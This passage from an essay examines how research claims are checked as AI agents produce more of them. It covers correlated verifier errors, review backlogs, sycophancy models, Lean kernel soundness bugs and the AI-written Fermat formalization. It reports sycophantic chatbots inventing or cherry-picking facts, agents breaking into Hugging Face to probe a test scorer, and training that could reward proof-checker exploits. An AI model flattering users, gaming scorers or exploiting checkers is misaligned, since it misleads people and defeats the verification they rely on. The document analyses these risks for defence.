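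| ρ | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 91 | 7 | 93% |
| 0.3 | 92 | 15 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 93 | 24 | 80% |
| 0.77 | 94 | 35 | 73% |
| 1 | 95 | 45 | 68% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the verifiers' errors roughly triples the number of false claims that get through. A less accurate second verifier can therefore be a better choice if it makes different mistakes. For example, one that lets through 20 per cent of false claims, four times as many as the first, would raise the share of accepted claims that are true to 91 per cent if its errors were independent of the first's.

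Language models can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They are trained on much the same text, so they can all learn mistakes that are common in it. Many have similar designs, and some are derived from the same earlier model. There are also some wrong answers that both people and models are prone to give.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if the models had picked among wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies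 and had different designs. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong when the key was wrong.

Later measurements also found that models' errors overlap strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human range comes from an earlier study. Unforeseeable events also push every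 forecaster's error in the same direction.

None of these figures measures ρ for verdicts on research claims, so the 0.77 row of the table is only an illustration. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who also used some models to grade others. The graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, which is also how a false claim gets past a second checker.

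### Trying again until something passes

Agents can also resubmit rejected claims. Suppose each false claim gets 20 attempts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, so about 64 per cent of the 900 false claims, or 577, pass at least once, along with practically all of the 100 true ones. The share of accepted claims that are true drops from 68 per cent to 15 per cent. With unlimited attempts, every claim would eventually pass, and the share would fall to 10 per cent, the same as before checking.

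This result depends on the assumption of independence. Lean returns the same output for the same file every time, so resubmitting a file doesn't raise its chance of being accepted. The calculation better fits a noisy verifier, such as a language model whose assessment of a manuscript changes from run to run, or an experiment that draws a new random sample each time. A scientist who runs 20 independent statistical tests on pure noise, each with the usual 5 per cent threshold, has the same 64 per cent chance of getting at least one false positive.

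The remedy for repeated attempts is to count them and make the test stricter. If each attempt lets through only 0.25 per cent of false claims, 20 attempts together let through at most 5 per cent, whether or not they are independent. The stricter test will usually reject more true claims as well, and it works only if the verifier knows how many attempts there were. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) looks for seven things in AI research systems, including disclosure of how results were selected. Of the 24 working systems examined, 83 per cent had released their code, but only 38 per cent had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Without such records, an outsider can't tell how many attempts came before a result.

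In the cases so far, extra attempts succeeded by luck. Selecting hard for a high score also favours claims that score well because of the verifier's flaws. Suppose a program scores candidate results, and a bug gives top marks to one candidate in 500 regardless of quality. If an agent generates ten candidates and keeps the best, the chance that any triggers the bug is about 2 per cent, and the winner is usually a good candidate. If it generates 1,000, the chance is about 86 per cent, and the winner is usually a candidate of ordinary quality that triggered the bug, so the larger search usually produces a worse result.

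If a verifier's scores are off only by small random amounts, picking the highest-scoring candidate still tends to pick something good, though not as good as its score indicates. Rare, large errors are more harmful, and a small test of the verifier would probably miss them. An agent that learns from the verifier's scores increases the harm, because it can produce more candidates like the ones that scored well. The verifier's *f* then rises even though the verifier hasn't changed, and an estimate of *f* made on ordinary claims no longer applies.

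### The weakest link

A proof checker largely escapes these problems as far as the proof is concerned. Ding and colleagues describe such programs as sound and deterministic, which is fair if the kernel is correct. But people still have to do the statement check. Let *a* be the chance that the checker has accepted an invalid proof and *b* the chance that the statement is wrong. If the two are independent, the chance of some error is

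1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*),

which is close to *a* + *b* when both are small.

If *a* is one in a million and *b* is one in twenty (figures invented for illustration), the total chance of error is 5.0001 per cent, and a perfect proof check would only reduce it to 5 per cent. Running several independent Lean checkers has almost no effect because they all read the same faulty statement, so their errors of this type have a correlation of 1. Halving the rate of faulty statements almost halves the total. After a point, effort is therefore better spent on checking the statement than the proof, and the Flyspeck team took great care over the statement check.

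Similar reasoning applies to results that build on one another. If a paper depends on ten earlier claims, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 82 per cent. If the claims share errors so that they are either all true or all false, the chance stays at 98 per cent, but a single mistake makes all ten false.

### When submissions outgrow review

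The calculations above assume that somebody has time to check every claim. Suppose referees can examine 1,000 claims a month and agents submit 1,200. The backlog grows by 200 a month, so after a year 2,400 claims are waiting and a new one waits more than two months. After five years, the wait is a year. The backlog keeps growing until submissions fall or capacity rises.

Delays begin well before that point. In the simplest model from queueing theory, submissions arrive at random times, one panel reviews them in order, and some reviews take much longer than others. If the panel can review μ submissions a week and receives an average of λ, the average time from submission to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) weeks. A panel with a capacity of ten a week takes about a day and a half when it receives five, one week when it receives nine, and ten weeks when it receives 9.9. A small increase in submissions could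 therefore overwhelm a journal that is just keeping up.

In practice, institutions limit their backlogs. They may spend less time on each claim, which is likely to raise *f*. If *f* doubles to 10 per cent in the running example, the verifier accepts 95 true claims and 90 false ones, so only 51 per cent of accepted claims are true. They may instead turn some claims away unread. If they choose these at random, the accepted claims are no less reliable, but the institution loses true results in proportion to the share of claims it turns away.

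*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) argues that this problem is already visible at machine-learning conferences, which receive tens of thousands of submissions, and that agents will make it far worse. Mo calculates that if agents' capabilities double every four to seven months while human checking stays constant, the gap could grow 250-fold to 30,000-fold in five years. This is a poor forecast of volume, because the doubling time refers to the length of the tasks agents can complete, not the number of claims they submit, and because agents can do some of the checking too. In the queue model, however, any lasting excess of submissions over checking capacity, however small, is enough to cause the problem.

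Mo proposes automated checks for routine matters, human inspection of random samples and anything flagged, and full review of high-stakes claims. This could keep the number of claims that reach people within their capacity. But most claims would depend on the automated checks, whose errors may correlate with those of the agents that wrote the claims.

### How much researchers should tell one another

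Researchers pursue different claims depending on what they learn from colleagues, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman has modelled how much they should share. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, he imagines four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or try a new one that might be better or worse. They initially put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

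The new treatment is better, but suppose both trials happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a 40 per cent chance if the new treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse. When all four researchers hear both results and update by Bayes' theorem, their probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are below one half, so everyone goes back to the old treatment. Because using it produces no evidence about the new one, they never return to the better treatment. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the mistake.

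Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In a "cycle", each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, while in a "complete" network, each sees everyone's results. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, researchers in a cycle settled on the better treatment more often, but those in a complete network reached it much faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same trade-off between reliability and speed.

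Research on stomach ulcers may be an example. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that this bacterium is the main cause of ulcers, and received a Nobel Prize in 2005. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) argues that a community needs disagreement that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then ends. Either limited communication or stubborn initial beliefs can produce this pattern, but with both, the community may never agree. Zollman's researchers spread themselves among methods without the desire for glory that Kitcher's chemists need.

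The main reply, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016), points out that the two treatments in Zollman's simulations were very hard to tell apart, because the old one succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent. When Rosenstock and colleagues raised the second figure to 51 per cent, with six researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage over the complete network shrank to about two percentage points. At 53 per cent and above, it effectively disappeared. Larger groups also reduced it. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle always found the better treatment and the complete network found it 99.12 per cent of the time, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network took 20.

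Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that restricting communication is poor advice, since collecting more data or adding researchers improves accuracy without the delay that restriction causes. They seem right, because a community can rarely know in advance whether it is in the narrow range where restriction helps. They accept, however, that temporary disagreement is valuable.

Adding AI agents might not help as much as adding researchers. Zollman's researchers start with randomly chosen beliefs, so some of them usually try the new treatment. Copies of one model would tend to choose the same method in Kitcher's example. In Zollman's model, they might all start out thinking the chance that the new treatment is better is just below one half, and then none of them would ever try it, however they communicated.

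What researchers share with each other can affect their conclusions, as can how much they share. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulate agents that hold two rival theories of combustion at once. The phlogiston theory predicts that burning material releases a substance and gets lighter, while the oxygen theory predicts that it takes up oxygen and gets heavier. In one simulation, eight agents measure how much gas the material takes up and eight measure its change in mass. When the agents share only what each theory predicts, the gas group favours phlogiston and the mass group favours oxygen. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups come to favour oxygen.

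This doesn't contradict Zollman, because the agents in Hallgren and colleagues' model keep receiving the same measurements whichever theory they prefer. In Zollman's model, researchers stop receiving evidence about a treatment once they stop using it, which makes early agreement dangerous. Neither model includes agents that invent a new theory.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model errors among language models that exchange messages as an infection that agents can catch and recover from. If every link carries a fixed amount of communication, more links help agents pool evidence but also help errors spread. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its links, then in their basic case adding links doesn't change the early risk of errors spreading. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling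 Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in simulations where every agent ran on the same model, false claims from well-connected agents spread faster and further than those from agents with few connections. True claims also spread better from well-connected agents, so what spreads depends largely on which agents become well connected.

### An assistant that tends to agree

The smallest community is one person and one assistant. Chatbots are often sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with and flatter their users, partly because developers train them on human ratings and people rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether sycophancy could mislead someone who reasons perfectly from what they hear.

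In the model, a user wants to know which of two views is true and starts out considering them equally likely. In each round the user states one view, choosing it with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The assistant then privately receives two facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the true view. In a fraction π of rounds the assistant is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the view the user has just stated, making something up if necessary. In the rest it is impartial and reports one of the two facts at random. A "catastrophic" spiral occurs if the user becomes 99 per cent confident of the false view within 100 rounds.

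A user who assumes that the assistant is impartial multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each supporting fact and divides them by 1.5 for each opposing one. To reach 99 per cent confidence in the false view, the user must hear 12 more facts for it than against it. Fewer than 1 per cent of conversations with an impartial assistant lead to this result. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, π, and found that the result was clearly more common even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of the users ended up convinced of the false view. An assistant that made things up at random, regardless of what the user had said, did less harm.

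Requiring the assistant to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't solve it, because the assistant could still choose which facts to report. A fact picked at random supports the false view 40 per cent of the time, but when two facts are available, at least one supports it 64 per cent of the time. Once a user mostly states the false view, a truthful but fully sycophantic assistant can therefore usually report a fact that supports it.

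Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. This is a better test of perfect reasoning, because the first user is mistaken about the assistant. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial assistant for π between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher levels the flattery was easier to detect, and the rate fell. When the assistant was truthful and the user was informed, spirals were still more common than with an impartial assistant from π = 0.2 upwards. The truthful assistant misled informed users more often than the one that made things up, probably because a biased selection of facts is harder to notice than invented facts.

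*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations and found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages. Because the study examined delusional spirals, it can't show how often chatbots flatter other users, or researchers in particular, in this way.

The model's most important assumption is that the user learns only through the assistant. A researcher who also runs experiments has another source, and its benefit can be roughly estimated from the model's numbers. Each supporting or opposing fact counts as one step. When a user already holds the false view and believes the assistant is impartial, a truthful but fully sycophantic assistant moves them an average of 0.28 steps per round in the wrong direction. One fact per round from an impartial source moves them back an average of 0.2 steps, which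 slows the drift, and two such facts per round reverse it.

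## Audits of proof checkers: what a formal check establishes

The weakest-link calculation in the previous section used invented error rates. Lean's record in 2026 shows where errors enter and which checks catch them, though it doesn't provide real rates.

### From source code to a verdict

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. The claim that there are infinitely many of them is a famous conjecture, far beyond the reach of a one-line proof. Yet Lean accepts this file:

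```
import Mathlib

theorem infinitely_many_twin_primes (n : Nat) :
    ∃ p : Nat, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

Here ∃ means "there exists", → means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". This text is the source code. A large program called the elaborator processes it first, filling in the details people leave out when they write mathematics. It works out what kind of object each symbol stands for, finds the cited rules in the library, and runs any automated search the author has requested. It outputs a proof term, a single expression that records every inference.

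The kernel then checks the term by working out its type and comparing that type with the statement, since in Lean's logic a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works with few kinds of object, which ammkrn's *What is the kernel?* lists as names, expressions, declarations and "universe levels" (these keep types of different sizes apart). Carneiro (2024) explains that the elaborator already has its own type checker, so the kernel's separate one serves as a backup.

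Finally, the user can ask Lean to trace everything a theorem's proof depends on and list the axioms it uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, and a gap that the author marked "to do" shows up as an extra one. Authors can also assume other people's theorems as axioms. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a formalization by the company Axiom Math that extends the Riemann result to other functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three declared outside axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that each one matches the published theorem it represents.

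The twin-prime file passes all of this, and its theorem is true, but the theorem is weaker than the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. For *n* = 100, it only requires a number *p* such that *if* *p* is greater than 100, then *p* and *p* + 2 are both prime. The number 0 meets this requirement because it isn't greater than 100. Lean doesn't check whether the title matches the statement. Replacing the arrow with ∧ would turn the statement into the real conjecture, and Lean would then reject the proof.

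### Four questions about Lean code

Mathematician Kevin Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) sets out four questions that people should answer before relying on Lean code, especially code written by an AI system. Buzzard was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. For many of them, nobody had yet answered all four questions, although he had no reason to expect problems.

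| Question | Who or what can answer it | What can get through if nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? | A person who knows the mathematics and some Lean | A valid proof of a different theorem |
| Does the code compile? | Anyone with a large enough computer | Code that Lean would reject |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A tool that compares statements and lists axioms | A gap, an extra assumption or an altered definition |
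| Is the proof valid? | Several independent kernels | A proof that exploits a bug in one kernel |

Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's example of a bad statement is a version that fails to exclude zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement, but no proof of it will compile, so the mistake should eventually come to light. The twin-prime file is more dangerous because its statement is true but not the intended one, so a proof can compile without exposing the mistake.

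Both of these statements fit in a line or two, but one proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. Axiom has also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those carefully. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

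If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. A valid proof is therefore evidence that the code defines these groups correctly, but it doesn't rule out every mistake. If the definition of "simple" were too narrow, or an entry in the list let in too many groups, the theorem would still be true but weaker than its title implies.

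Buzzard also reports that of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, around 38, or 13 per cent, have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. The 13 per cent therefore measures how often a reader would be wrong to assume that the attached code covers the main theorem, not how often AI systems mistranslate theorems. To measure mistranslation, experts would have to compare a sample of machine-written statements with the originals, including statements like the other 252, which at least aim at the main theorem.

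Authors are often the best people to check a formal statement, because they know what they meant. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his own papers had been formalized correctly, although he was "likely the *worst* student in the class". A language model writes the code, and for some projects a person guides the definitions and statements. This is one enthusiast's account, and his confidence could be mistaken, but it suggests that the training needn't take long. Readers from outside the field have a harder task. The project *New Foundations is consistent*, which verifies a proof about a 1937 set theory, helps them with a paper that translates its Lean definitions back into English.

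Compiling takes less judgment but sometimes needs a lot of hardware. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines Anthropic had generated for Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had isolated the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files.

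Successful compilation doesn't guarantee that a proof is valid either, because Lean files can contain programs that run while Lean is processing them, and a malicious program can interfere with the result. Lean's display can also mislead. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical short proof with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The firm found the underlying flaw while using GPT-5.6 to try out a method of code review. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

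Comparator, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, protects against much of this. The user supplies a trusted file containing the statement, and a list of permitted axioms. The tool compiles the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports the result, compares the theorem with the trusted statement, and has the kernel check the exported proof. The user still has to trust the sandbox, which needs an extra safeguard against a known vulnerability until Linux 7.1 fixes it. Anyone who downloads a ready-made copy of Mathlib also has to trust that nobody has changed its definitions. Comparing the statements doesn't protect against a bug in the kernel.

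### The kernel bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to prove anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper about a checker of the same name, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history.

On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a Lean 4 kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such programs could already subvert the check in cruder ways, and the bug didn't affect comparator.

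Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, traced the failure to two unrelated bugs in a postmortem quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel omitted a check on certain complicated type definitions, while nanoda made that check but omitted a different one. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

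Nanoda's own bug had been public for a week by then. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Lean4lean had the same bug as the kernel because its code for these definitions is a port of the kernel's. Lean (2026) warned that the bug could be exploited even against comparator and advised anyone checking possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

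In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more soundness bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. One made the kernel's results depend on what it had checked earlier. An OpenAI agent produced two exploits for this bug, and nanoda rejected both. Another bug let the kernel accept expressions it should have rejected, and nanoda wrongly accepted them too. The third was in the memory management underneath the kernel, so it didn't affect checkers that ran outside Lean's own runtime system.

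People and models were looking much harder for soundness bugs in Lean during the two months when five were found, so the count doesn't show that Lean got worse. All five bugs required deliberately constructed input, so the author of an ordinary Lean file would be very unlikely to trigger one by accident. The kernel's false-accept rate is probably still close to zero for accidental errors, but it could be close to 1 against an opponent who knows of an unfixed bug.

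Much therefore depends on whether AI agents behave like honest authors. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he hasn't yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI agents under test broke into the company Hugging Face, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. A proof checker is also a scorer, so training that rewards a model for every proof Lean accepts would also reward any exploit that worked. Breitner's experience is reassuring about agents so far, but it is a poor guide to models trained this way.

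*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a wager that, within a year, an incorrect Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The Collatz file wouldn't have qualified, because any reviewer, including Claude, could discover the cheat. Kumar used the file to publicise his new company, which relies on Candle, a rival checker he helped write.

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. The reason, already given in slides that Lean published in June, is that a disagreement between two independent kernels exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone. The Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In the round that included Lean 4.35.0, 27 accepted none of the invalid proofs and nine accepted at least one. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof,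 a small example of correlated errors. Those six include two pairs of checkers with nearly identical names, and the checkers in each pair probably share code.

Even a perfect score covers only the mistakes someone has thought to test for. The Arena also does not test what happens before a proof reaches the checker. Breitner (2026) called it a "safe walled garden" in January because its checkers only have to decide whether the proof in an exported file is good or bad. This limit matters because, according to Lean, some of the bugs are dangerous only when a malicious program runs beside the kernel, while others survive export and need a second checker to catch them.

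The developers also made the kernel stricter. It now double-checks some of the rules it generates and limits the size of the numbers it computes. Lean requires a recent version of an outside arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results. A separate project, the Kernel Logic Renovation, is changing Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write.

In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson responds to the Collatz episode by questioning how much Lean puts in its kernel. HOL Light, the checker used for most of Flyspeck, constructs complicated types outside its kernel, so a mistake in that code couldn't create a false theorem. Lean's kernel handles such types itself, and the Collatz bug was in that code. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

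### A checker that comes with a proof

Adding checkers makes it less likely, but not impossible, that a bad proof will pass them all. Breitner, who works on Lean, thinks the real solution is a verified checker, a program proved never to accept a proof of a false statement. He had just created one, con-leche, when the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November, and people used con-leche to check it.

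An earlier attempt of his shows how such a guarantee can work. It interprets Lean's logic in set theory, with every Lean expression standing for a set. A statement stands for the set of its proofs, which is empty if the statement is false. Whenever the checker accepts a term as a proof of a statement, it must also show that the term's set is a member of the statement's set. Whenever it simplifies an expression, it must show that the new expression stands for the same set as the old one. A checker that does this at every step can't accept a proof of a false statement, because that proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

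The earlier program produced these justifications again for every proof it checked. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it. A verified checker instead needs a single proof about the program that covers every possible input file. In the Arena, con-leche checks Mathlib in 17 minutes of processor time, compared with about 34 for the official kernel. It gives no wrong verdicts, but no verdict on nine of the 247 tests with a known answer.

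The guarantee holds only if set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's logic needs more than the usual axioms of set theory. *Lean4Lean* cites an earlier proof that Lean is consistent relative to standard set theory with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets too large to build from smaller ones by the usual operations. Most mathematicians would probably accept that assumption.

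Trusting con-leche also requires someone to read the formal statement of its guarantee and confirm that it means what Breitner claims, which is the statement check again. Con-leche is a Lean program, so if Lean's kernel checked its correctness proof, a kernel bug could have let a bad proof through. This is less of a worry because the Arena includes con-leche among its test files, and most of the other checkers accept it. The proof is about con-leche's source code, so it wouldn't rule out a fault in Lean's runtime system, where September's memory bug was.

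Con-ron may help with that last problem, because it is written in Rust and doesn't run on Lean's system. Its scores in the Arena match con-leche's exactly, and it takes a little over half the time. The name and scores suggest it is a translation of con-leche. If so, the original proof would cover it only if somebody also showed that the translation is faithful.

### Verifiers that AI helps to build

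Breitner began the earlier program on 30 July by explaining to Claude what he wanted, then revised it for several weeks. One by-product was a tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated types from a few simple ones and proves that the new versions follow the same rules. He announced it on 17 August in a forum channel for AI-authored projects. In September it caught both exploits that OpenAI's agent had produced, as nanoda did.

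Hindustan Times reports that Claude also helped to produce the Riemann proof that people later checked with con-leche. This may seem worrying, because the same family of models helped to write the proof and to develop the ideas behind its verifier. A model could have a blind spot that affects both, or could leave a weakness in the checker that a later model exploits.

This worry is weaker than it looks for a verified checker. If the correctness proof is sound and its statement is right, the checker won't accept a false theorem, whoever wrote the code. Any flaw, accidental or deliberate, would have to be in something the proof doesn't cover, such as the definition of a correct verdict, the runtime system or the kernel that checked the proof. People can focus their scrutiny on those parts and test them with other tools. It would be unwise to let Claude write the definition of correctness and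 then rely on Claude alone to confirm it.

Unverified checkers have no such protection, and the number of them in the Arena may give false comfort. If one model wrote ten checkers after reading the official kernel's source code, all ten could easily contain the same mistake, even if each was in a different programming language. People also work from existing code, as lean4lean's ported code shows, so how a checker was written matters more than whether a person or a model wrote it. A checker written from a description of Lean's logic, without reference to the existing code, is more likely to contain different mistakes.

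Lean4lean may eventually provide another verified checker. Breitner mentions rumours that its underlying theory is now complete but unpublished because only AI did the work.

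## Case reports from mathematics

A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its axioms, but people also want to know who chose the problem, who found the argument and whether anyone understands it. The answers differ widely across five projects between 2020 and 2026. In the earliest, a mathematician understood his own proof better because other people formalized it. In the most famous, the proof passed its checks while its author was still trying to understand parts of it.

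### A mathematician who doubted his own proof

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked for help checking a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. The theorem concerns "liquid vector spaces", which they devised so that mathematicians could use the tools of algebra in analysis, the study of limits and continuous change. He wrote on Kevin Buzzard's blog that he had struggled with the proof for much of 2019 and still had small doubts about it. Groups around the world were studying his lecture notes, but as far as he knew, all had stopped before reaching this proof. He also admitted that he had sometimes persuaded people with wrong arguments.

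A team led by Johan Commelin took up the challenge, which Scholze had named the Liquid Tensor Experiment. They worked from a "blueprint", a plain-language version of the proof divided into small steps, with a record of which steps depend on which. Scholze answered their questions. By the end of May 2021 they had formalized the part that worried him most, and in July 2022 they finished the whole theorem. They also wrote files of examples to show that their definitions behaved as mathematicians would expect, which helped outsiders with the statement check.

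The proof turned out to be right, apart from small slips. Scholze said that explaining it to the team taught him that it works by turning a difficult problem about real numbers into a more manageable one about integers. Commelin also found a simpler construction that could replace a complicated one in the original. People did every step, from choosing the question to writing the Lean code, and some of the benefit came from having to work slowly.

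### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. Buzzard has led a project to formalize it since 2024, on a five-year grant of £1 million. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic had Claude agents attempt the same formalization, which they finished in eleven days.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how AI agents divided the work using Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements. Each statement has its own card. An agent that takes a card can prove the statement outright or prove it by assuming other statements. Those statements then become cards too, and other agents can work on them at the same time, because a proof only needs the statements below it and not their proofs. When agents have proved everything below a card, the platform marks that card as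 proved. Fermat's Last Theorem was at the top of the graph from the first day. On the evening of 17 August, an agent proved the last open card, and within seconds the platform marked the cards that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The weakness of this arrangement is that an agent can spend hours building on a false statement, so other agents usually checked each statement first. About an hour and a half before the end, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved as a reviewer. The reviewer had assumed that two maps must be the same if they agree after their results are multiplied by some number. This fails for the same reason that 3 and 9 are different numbers but both give 6 when doubled on a twelve-hour clock. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction. That morning, another false lemma had passed one review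 before a different agent computed a case that the first reviewer had only reasoned about.

So agents built on one model catch some of each other's mistakes, at least when one of them calculates and the other doesn't. It is harder to tell how many they miss, because Claude chose most of the excerpts that Anthropic published, and the company did not independently verify the mathematics in them. A false lemma that every reviewer missed would have wasted time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem false, because no agent could have given Lean a valid proof of the lemma.

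People wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line goal, but they occasionally commented on priorities. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes one such comment, "Push Mazur to be done soon", which refers to a theorem by Barry Mazur that the proof needs. An earlier attempt had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating. The Next Web credits the platform for the later success and says nothing else changed. That explanation is plausible, but the second attempt also had a new system for running the agents, and about 7 per cent of the final proof, excluding automatically generated text, came from the failed runs.

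The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, produced at an average of nearly two a minute, in about 13 million lines of Lean. Prove2Me checks cards one at a time, so it could label two statements "proved" even if each proof assumed the other statement. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled every card outside the platform and then built the whole tree as a single Lean project, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the final statement was the intended one, and nanoda accepted every declaration. The build also derives Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so an odd definition partway through the proof can't have weakened the result.

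Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool himself. To look for signs of cheating, he also had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and he inspected the roughly 100 lines it found. These lines defined a harmless shortcut for writing proofs. He considers it extremely unlikely that the agents finished the job by exploiting a bug.

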